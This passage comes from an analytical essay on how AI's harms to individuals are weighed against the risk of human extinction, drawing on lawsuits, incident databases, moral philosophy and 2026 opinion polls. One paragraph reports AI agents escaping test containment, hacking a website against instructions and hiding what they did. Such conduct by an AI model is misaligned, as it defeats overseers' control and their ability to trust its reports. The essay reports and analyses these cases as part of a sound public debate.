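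Much of what readers first learn about these deaths comes from the families' side. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, headed its press release with a parent's statement ending "I can no longer talk to mine." The headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* also begins with one young woman, and the story covers her mother's claims in court. Chat records can show what a system wrote to someone, but they are much weaker evidence of what that person would have done without it.

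States have also begun to sue OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits that share long passages. State officials sue on behalf of the public, so their complaints don't need to centre on one child.

Reporters covering AI-made sexual images often cannot name the victims. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that schoolmates had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. Because the girls were minors, Miriam Al Adib, a gynaecologist whose daughter was among them, became the public face of the case. In 2024 a juvenile court put 15 of the schoolmates on probation, but it did not deal with the people who ran the app.

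Reporters could identify a responsible company more easily in January 2026, when users of X were asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over images of herself, so reporters could write about a specific person.

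### Why incident databases miss so many people

Researchers who want to count such cases depend mostly on journalists to find them first. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, gathers the news reports about an event into one entry, and anyone can submit a link for its editors to check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to scan the news.

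Totals from these databases are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database counts the Dutch scandal, which hurt tens of thousands of families, as one incident, and it can count the death of one teenager the same way. Stanford University's AI Index used the database to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. That rise may partly reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more reporters covering it. The databases can also overstate harm, because they may list an allegation long before a court tests it.

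News reports almost never include people who don't know that a system judged them. An applicant rejected by a computer may get the same email as one rejected by a manager, so neither has a reason to contact a reporter. Even people who suspect something may not be able to prove it. Some Dutch parents who asked the tax authority for their files received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely. ProPublica chose Florida partly because its public-records law is strong, and similar errors in a state with a weaker law might have stayed hidden.

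The same goes for places with little press coverage, or little coverage in English. Mathias Habib's family waited three months without information from the Lebanese authorities before finding American lawyers. They are the first plaintiffs from the Middle East among the 33 cases, according to Focal News. Because the case went to a Californian court, a death in Lebanon became local news in San Francisco. Without the lawsuit, an English-language database might have had nothing to record. A low count from a country may therefore reflect its newspapers and courts more than its AI systems.

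### Why a risk to humanity has no victim to interview

Journalists have long assumed that readers care more about one person than about a statistic, and psychologists have tested the idea. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to many unnamed ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known experiment in 2007. They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in several African countries gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have made people less generous.

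A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that the identifiable victim effect was very small on average. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

Other research examines how weakly people respond to very large numbers. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000, about eleven times as many lives for the same grant. People seem to have judged the institute more by the share of the threatened group it saved than by the number of lives.

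It isn't clear what this implies for extinction. If people become less sensitive to differences between large numbers, eight billion deaths may not move them much more than eight million. But if they respond to the share of people who die, extinction should affect them strongly, since that share would be 100%. Neither experiment asked about extinction or AI.

Human extinction has not happened, so a story about it has no victims or bereaved parents. Journalists can interview only people who expect it, such as Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Readers learned his age, his employers and how close he had been to receiving his shares, much as they might learn about the plaintiff in a lawsuit. These details helped readers judge whether he was sincere, but they were hardly evidence about the danger.

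Scholars had noticed the gap between the two kinds of story before ChatGPT existed. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The academics thought negative stories about AI were either "existentially spectacular", about machines surpassing people and taking over, or "individually threatening", about a risk to someone's livelihood or safety. The study recorded their impressions and did not count actual stories. The Dutch scandal fits neither type well, because a public office harmed a large group of people.

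### Four ways of connecting the two

Commentators who write about both kinds of harm usually connect them in one or more of four ways.

Some commentators argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from matters such as jobs. The technology writer Brian Merchant rejects extinction as firmly as Seymour does, but suggests in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that the fear may strengthen the movement against large technology companies.

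In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic accepts that rogue agents and superintelligence deserve some worry, but thinks a fixation on them makes people forget the harms from error-prone software already in use. His main example is from the spring of 2026, when an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and aircraft had taken off to support boarding the ship before officials discovered the mistake. A source told CNN, which broke the story, that AI "almost started a war".

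Marcetic calls the extinction debate beside the point in many ways, but he also warns that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten humanity's survival. He uses that threat to explain why an ordinary chatbot error matters. The example is a good argument against the idea that only a very intelligent machine could endanger everyone. It is weaker evidence of how close the two countries came to war, because people caught the mistake in time and the phrase about war comes from one source.

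Others see individual cases as early evidence that developers cannot control their systems. Nate Soares made this argument to the *Guardian* in September 2025, citing the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose parents had sued OpenAI after his suicide. Soares said that encouraging a teenager to die was "not a behaviour the creators wanted", and he expected the same problem to become catastrophic in more intelligent systems.

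The strongest objection is that harm from a faulty product does not show a danger to humanity. Faulty brakes kill people, but that doesn't mean cars could wipe out humanity. When a chatbot misjudges a desperate teenager, the error may even be evidence of how limited such systems are. Engineers can also correct a fault once they know about it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that developers can manage AI's dangers by improving systems gradually and building countermeasures as they go.

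People who share Soares's view reply that their argument rests on how developers train AI systems, not on how many people the fault harmed. Developers use much the same methods to build more powerful systems, so they would lack control over those systems too. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but a more powerful system might be able to prevent its own withdrawal. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, adds that humanity would get no second attempt after an existential failure.

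In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments from the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into premises. In their analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at present, but disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from failures. Adam Raine's death cannot settle either disagreement. At most, it supports an earlier step in the argument, that training can produce behaviour nobody intended.

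Even that step is disputed, including by the families' own lawyers. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre is involved in the San Francisco cases, told reporters that the platforms made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy above safety. If he is right, OpenAI had control but used it badly. It is also possible that a company deliberately trained for engagement but did not foresee what that would do to a suicidal user.

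Escapes from test environments are better evidence for Soares's argument than a chatbot's bad advice, because they look more like a loss of control. Leigh Phillips relies on them in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions to stay off the web, and they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had also escaped containment during tests. Phillips compares sceptics to people who conclude from "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" that wolves don't exist. However, the escapes injured no identifiable person, and the agents did not put themselves permanently beyond human correction.

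A third group of commentators traces both kinds of harm to the same corporate power. Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing AI's risks, from labour-market upheaval to security threats, means confronting the industry's concentrated power. The subtitle of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future, whether or not extinction is likely. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* links the ambitions of "tech oligarchs" to the devaluing of workers, the raiding of citizens' data and the diversion of energy, without relying on a prediction of extinction.

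This approach has the practical advantage that people who fear extinction and people who dismiss that risk can support the same limits on a company. It explains some cases much better than others. A public authority ruined the Dutch families by acting on its own idea of fraud. In Almendralejo, a company supplied the app, but schoolchildren chose the victims. Breaking up the largest AI companies would not have protected the Dutch families and might not have prevented the harm in Almendralejo.

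The fourth connection treats present harms as stages of one process. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI which works exactly as intended will gradually weaken liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly. AI would only have to strengthen existing trends, such as the concentration of capital. This could happen without malicious users, and even while people become better off. The argument resembles the accounts of accumulative existential risk.

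On this view, an individual case matters because of how it affects everyone else's ability to correct mistakes. A wrong benefit decision weakens that ability less if parliament can expose it and bring down a government, as the Dutch parliament helped to do, and more if parents can no longer find a human official who can reverse it. The Dutch case fits Butterick's view imperfectly because, although the authority's abuses lasted for years, journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually stopped them.

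### Who speaks and who is missing

Executives, researchers and former employees supply most of the quotations in stories about extinction. Industry voices were prominent even before the recent warnings. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 British articles about AI from 2018 and found that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

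Mollick made a similar complaint in November 2026. When Mills asked him which story journalists were missing, he said he wanted closer reporting on what happens inside companies. He was "shocked at how little worker-manager perspectives come up" and said, "It's all tech people talk." His own evidence in the interview came largely from conversations with chief executives. He said most of them do not want to replace all their staff. Workers and managers at the same companies might describe them differently.

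The academics whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed also wanted different people to tell stories about AI. They thought technology companies, popular media and science-fiction writers dominated, while few people told stories about ordinary work, care for the elderly or what people want from AI. Because these interviewees were scholars, the study includes few of the voices it identifies as missing.

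Some families are heard through lawsuits, but to sue they need a lawyer, a defendant and some evidence. Data workers, who label the text and images used to train AI systems, have a harder time being heard. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's safety training. The four workers he interviewed spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

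## By what arguments is one kind of harm said to matter more?

People who rank AI's risk to humanity against its harms to individuals usually answer one of three questions: which harm would be worse, where the next dollar or hour of work should go, or who should decide. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. Someone can believe that extinction would be the worst event in history and still spend the next dollar on preventing wrongful arrests, because it might achieve more there. Commentators often argue well about which harm is worse, then assume they have also shown where effort should go.

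### Eight billion people, and everyone after them

The simplest argument for putting humanity first multiplies the number of people who could die by the probability that they will. It assumes that every death counts equally, that twice as many deaths are twice as bad, and that a chance of harm matters in proportion to its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone comes to 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. This figure is an average over the possible outcomes, not a forecast. In 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies, and in the remaining case everyone does.

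This calculation counts only people alive today. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known argument for also counting future people. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%, though he believed most people think the opposite. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone else would add only 80 million deaths. But the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Killing the last 1% would therefore also prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

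Parfit pointed out that people with quite different values could agree with him. Utilitarians would object to the loss of future happiness, and others, who see little value in a sum of happiness, to the loss of future science and art and of the chance to achieve a just world.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates how many future lives are at stake. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there is room for 10^16 future lives, or 10 million billion. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and accepts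 that there are other moral aims. Toby Ord also stresses that the existence of potentially trillions of people depends on what this generation does.

The number of expected deaths measures the size of the problem. People deciding where to direct their effort also need to know how much that effort would reduce the risk.

| Effect of a programme on the risk | Expected lives saved, counting people alive today | Expected lives saved, counting 10^16 future lives |
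|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 9% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| Falls from 1% to 0.9% | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| Falls from 0.1% to 0.09% | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| Falls from 1% to 0.999% | 80,000 | 100 billion |
| Does not change | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that better medical software would certainly save 10,000 people. To do as much good, a programme against extinction would have to lower the risk by one in 800,000 if only people alive today count, or by one in a trillion if Bostrom's future lives count. Nobody could detect either change. The programme might even raise the risk. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful AI pushes nations to compete for it. If a warning speeds up a dangerous race, a well-meant campaign does huge expected harm, because the added risk is multiplied by the same number of lives.

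### Do future lives count, and how many will there be?

Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the second assumption. On his view, people should make others happy, but creating more happy people is morally neutral. People who are never conceived lose nothing, because they never exist. If this is right, extinction would still be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but the last column of the table is irrelevant.

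Parfit argued that an outcome can be bad without being worse for any particular person. If a country uses up its resources, it also changes who meets whom and when they have children. The people who live badly two centuries later would not have existed under a more careful policy. The wasteful policy did not make them worse off, but it still seems wrong.

However, counting every possible life leads to a result that Parfit found very hard to accept. If the best outcome is the one with the most of whatever makes life worth living, then some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in the book he found no theory that avoids it without causing other problems. So Bostrom's number depends on a way of adding up lives that Parfit rejected, even though the two agree about extinction.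 People who care about the future of art and justice can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but those values don't produce a figure to multiply.

A second problem concerns the number of lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts on the blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad first examines cumulative risk in Bostrom's calculation. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. For even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay at about two in a million per century. Bostrom reports that typical estimates of the risk for this century alone are 10–20%.

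If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would then add 0.2 × 5, or one century, on average. That is worth a great deal, but it is far less than a billion years. A high estimate of the risk therefore makes reducing it more urgent for people alive today but less valuable for the distant future, unless the risk later falls. Estimates of very large gains assume that it will fall, and some economists do think humanity may be passing through a temporary "time of perils".

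Even people who accept very large estimates of what is at stake in the far future need not always put preventing extinction first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that other ways of improving the far future can have about as much expected value as lowering existential risk.

### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones leaves future people out of his main calculation. He starts from the roughly $10 million value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's output to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

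Jones then adds assumptions about how far spending can reduce the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, to zero if the risk is 0.1%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the 1% risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main-case figure to 29.5%.

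Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values, still ignoring future people. The average was 8.1% of output, but a third of the runs gave zero. That spread seems more informative than the average, because nobody knows how effective spending would be and Jones chose the ranges by judgement.

The model also compares spending on AI risk with ordinary consumption, so the money could come from what people spend on cars and holidays. It doesn't compare hiring another safety researcher with hiring another lawyer for people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud, so someone who accepts every number in it could conclude that governments should spend much more on both.

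Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter on the limited role of longtermism, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Strong longtermism, as they discuss it, is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They think this view goes too far because it would support lowering existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that a democratic government cannot base its policy on it.

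### Small probabilities and false precision

Hospitals and courts already follow Price's rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid jailing innocent ones. Price takes these examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that people are responsible for weighing the consequences of their errors. Because ignoring a real risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating a false one, Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside, including *Nature*'s editors.

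Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Price concludes that people tend to distrust those who bring inconvenient messages, so attacks on a messenger's motives deserve little weight unless they bear on credibility.

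The comparison has limits, and Price admits some of them. The engineers had designed the system they were worried about, and the launch was the next morning. They could name the faulty part and an easy remedy, waiting for warmer weather, whereas AI researchers who expect disaster disagree about how it would happen and what would make it safe to go ahead.

An obvious objection to Price's principle is that it would let any imagined disaster outrank real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, remark that governments don't worry much about extinction through alien invasion. An invasion could also kill everyone, so a terrible outcome with a probability above zero can't be enough to give a risk priority. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger threatens something so dreadful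 that handing over the money seems rational even if the threat has only a tiny chance of being true.

Price would filter out such cases by listening to experts, since no comparable group of scientists expects an alien invasion. This filter is reasonable, but it makes the argument only as reliable as the experts' numbers.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to those numbers in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They call it false precision to treat a poll of AI researchers like the odds of a coin toss. People can estimate a coin's odds by counting the results of many tosses, but they have no past cases of superintelligence to count. Multiplying a probability based on such opinions by a nearly infinite future then gives a result that no present harm can match, however weak the opinions were.

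Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was either 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the choice of question would double the expected number of deaths, from 400 million to 800 million.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that forecasters favour disasters with short, simple chains of causes. They describe a longer route in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity then can't deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as misalignment, but say more research is needed to show that forecasters are biased against such routes. They also object that dignity and justice are left out of the calculation because nobody knows how to include them.

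Price answers that NASA had no large trials to rely on either. Safety decisions often rest on rough and contested estimates, and doing nothing is also a choice. Bostrom adds that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify. People should treat a cave as unsafe if they can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. If the estimated chance of disaster is one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much higher.

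The charge of false precision is convincing against claims about a millionth of a percentage point. It is much less convincing against the rougher claim that the risk is too high to ignore. Anyone who ignores the risk is acting as if its probability were close to zero, which is also an estimate without a track record. But a government can't use a number that doubles with the wording of a question to divide its budget between preventing extinction and preventing wrongful arrests.

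### Why present harms might come first

One argument for giving priority to existing harms is that they are certain. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book, the face-recognition researcher Joy Buolamwini (2023) writes that harmful systems in use are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". Expected-value reasoning already counts a certain harm in full, because its probability is one, but a very large uncertain harm can still count for more. Warnings about AI also don't generally require the system to be sentient. And acting only on harms that have already happened would mean not preparing for new ones, such as a society's first pandemic.

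Buolamwini's argument is stronger as a point about evidence and scale. Investigators can examine a false arrest, find its cause and check whether a new rule prevents the next one. She also wants people to look beyond sudden violence, and borrows the term "structural violence" from the sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the way institutions hurt people by keeping them from what they need. For example, a hospital's software may deny someone an organ transplant, or a screening program may deny someone a home. "AI systems can kill us slowly," she writes. Nobody has added up these deaths and losses, so the total could be larger than the well-known cases suggest.

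Another argument for giving more weight to harms to individuals is that someone is responsible for them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." A family that loses its benefits because of a faulty score needs help, and it also has a claim against the office that used the score. Loi and colleagues add that, on many moral views, benefits elsewhere can't outweigh a violation of basic rights. On those views, a company couldn't excuse a wrongful accusation by pointing to its safety research.

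Arguments about responsibility don't clearly show that present harms matter more, though. If developers knowingly put everyone at risk of death, everyone alive has a claim against them, and nobody agreed to take that risk. Jacob Coxon made this complaint when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Rights also limit what a company may do, but they are less useful to a regulator who can investigate only one of two violations.

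The argument from justice concerns who bears the harm. Gebru and colleagues name immigrants at "digital border walls", traumatised content workers, artists whose work companies take, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call existing dangers such as wrongful arrests "the real threat of artificial intelligence". They cite research on how automated decisions take power away from poor people and increase policing of Black and Indigenous families. Many people believe a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has little, and on that view these harms deserve more weight than the number of victims alone would give them.

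Giving extra weight to poor people's losses doesn't favor preventing extinction over other harms, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. But the weight would still apply to the poor people who died, and the argument doesn't show how large it should be. If the weight were ten, a harm to a thousand poor people would count as much as the same harm to ten thousand others, which is still a small number compared with the eight billion people extinction would kill.

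Bender and Hanna would reject that comparison because they consider the danger of extinction a fantasy. This is partly because they claim language models can't reason, which has held up poorly since they wrote in early 2024. Jones notes that by December of that year, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science on which specialists score about 70%. Bender and Hanna's evidence of present harm doesn't depend on that claim about reasoning.

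The last argument for putting harms to individuals first is that people already know what to do about them. Gebru and colleagues want companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Buolamwini supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, expected action against the risk of extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

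This difference has narrowed. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies now assess loss of control and weapons risks in their most capable models, although nobody can say how much that lowers the chance of extinction. Some present harms also lack an agreed remedy. For example, risk scores in court generally can't satisfy every reasonable test of fairness at once. The lack of a known solution to a problem may be a reason to fund more research on it.

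### Is the ranking a false choice?

Price wants regulation to cover both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about technology now can limit the choices people have later. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for *Time*, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent threats of extinction. A rule that makes companies disclose how they train and test a model could help both a rejected job applicant and a researcher looking for dangerous abilities. Buolamwini writes that companies that say their tools could end humanity could show they mean it by not releasing them, which would also serve both causes.

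Calo wrote that people can in theory attend to both kinds of harm, but that money and attention are finite, and that the 2023 statement on extinction itself used the word "priority". Loi and colleagues agree that work on the two could in principle be complementary, but they believe it remains "structurally at odds" as long as one side uses a method that lets extinction override everything else. That objection applies to Bostrom's calculation with 10^16 lives, but it has much less force against Price or against a cost-benefit analysis that counts only the living.

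Whether people have to choose between the two kinds of harm depends on the decision. One law can cover both, and legislators can pass it without agreeing on which is worse. But an inspector who spends an hour testing whether a model can help make bioweapons can't spend that hour auditing a welfare system. Even then, the better use of the hour depends on how much it would add to each task. A government with a hundred people working on one problem and none on the other might do more good by assigning its next hire to the neglected problem, even if it considers the other one worse.

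Gebru and colleagues don't want to leave such choices to technology executives, or to academics who largely depend on the industry's money. They say that the people most affected "should have a say". *Nature*'s editors made a similar demand on behalf of communities at particular risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog, mocked that demand as "standard lameness", but it made the better point that the editorial dismissed AGI risk without engaging with it.

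A fair procedure and a correct ranking are separate matters. A panel of welfare claimants, gig workers and former defendants might worry most about extinction, and a panel of AI executives might choose deepfakes. Including affected people can make the decision legitimate and bring in knowledge that executives lack. But it doesn't establish how likely extinction is, and it can't include people who aren't yet born.

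## What do people fear, and does reading about extinction change it?

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten humanity. Even more worry about fake videos, lost privacy and lost jobs, yet hardly any name AI as one of their main political concerns. In experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about extinction made readers rate that danger slightly higher. The headlines did not consistently lower readers' concern about AI's other harms.

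### The polls of autumn 2026

On 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's thread, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of all respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Some 52% chose the humans and 33% chose the agents. Both options were about harm to humanity, so the result doesn't show whether people worry more about present harms or extinction. People who chose the humans may have been thinking of phone scams, or of a terrorist with an engineered virus, which could lead to extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, described the result as worry about people using AI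 "to do harm to others", which covers much more than harm to humanity.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop. Slowing down was also the most popular of Quinnipiac's four options, with 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

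The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so these figures don't show which they would put first. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the survey, was most concerned about job losses, including his own. He brought up *Terminator*, and also imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

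Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how much they fear various things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes the latest results, from the spring, before the September warnings. The most feared AI harm was an institutional one, harm to the political process, which came third overall behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI replacing people at work came lower but in the top 25. The radio presenter who introduced these results joked about "AI destroying the world", although her colleague had just listed fears about politics and the economy.

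Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023 and 61% were in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks in general very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

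One possible reason is that Donald Trump called AI's risks a hoax that month and his supporters followed his lead. Liberals may also have come to distrust the AI companies more. The polls can't show whether either explanation is right. The amount of coverage doesn't seem to be the reason, at least up to 2024, because right-wing news sites mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones in the 27-country count.

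The change among liberals may be recent. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found that 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, almost exactly the same share as in April 2023. Either liberals became more worried after the survey, or they already had and another group had become less worried.

Polls from outside the United States are harder to compare. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026 after a week of warnings, but its headline is about AI's impact in general. The widest survey, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), drew on interviews in June 2025 with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked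 about AI specifically, 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "most important"

Polls can be quoted to show either that the public fears extinction or that it doesn't. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, found much lower numbers that summer by asking about likelihood and political priorities.

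| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds | The Express Tribune, published 16 September 2026 |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov, 31 March to 2 April 2026 |
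| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 |
| AI is one of their top two issues | 6% | The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 |

Timing may explain some of the gap between 73% and 45%, because Quinnipiac published its poll after the September warnings. Quinnipiac's question is also easier to say yes to, because a system could "potentially threaten" human survival without ending it. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. Without them, YouGov's share would be 45 out of 82, or 55%.

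People can be concerned about an event because they expect it, or because it would be terrible even if it's unlikely. An online YouGov poll of 1,000 American citizens, run from 7 to 11 April 2023, asked about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked fifth for concern, with 46% concerned, but seventh for likelihood, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely. The gap between the two measures was much larger for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely but only 42% were concerned about. Perhaps some believers expect such an end and don't dread it.

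YouGov ran that poll partly to test an earlier one, which had asked 20,810 people about AI and extinction just after quoting the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Some readers suspected that the quotation had frightened people into saying they were concerned. The new poll asked about the pause after the extinction question, listed AI beside the eight other causes and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

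Naming a cause did seem to raise concern. Before the poll mentioned any, 43% were concerned about the human race ending, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. A specific cause is easier to worry about than a general possibility, so polls that ask about AI and extinction probably find more worry than people would mention unprompted.

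People are also less likely to pick AI when they have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was not among the top three answers, which were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

The lowest figure in the table comes from The Argument's survey, which asked 3,008 registered voters about their priorities. A quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues. This group made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

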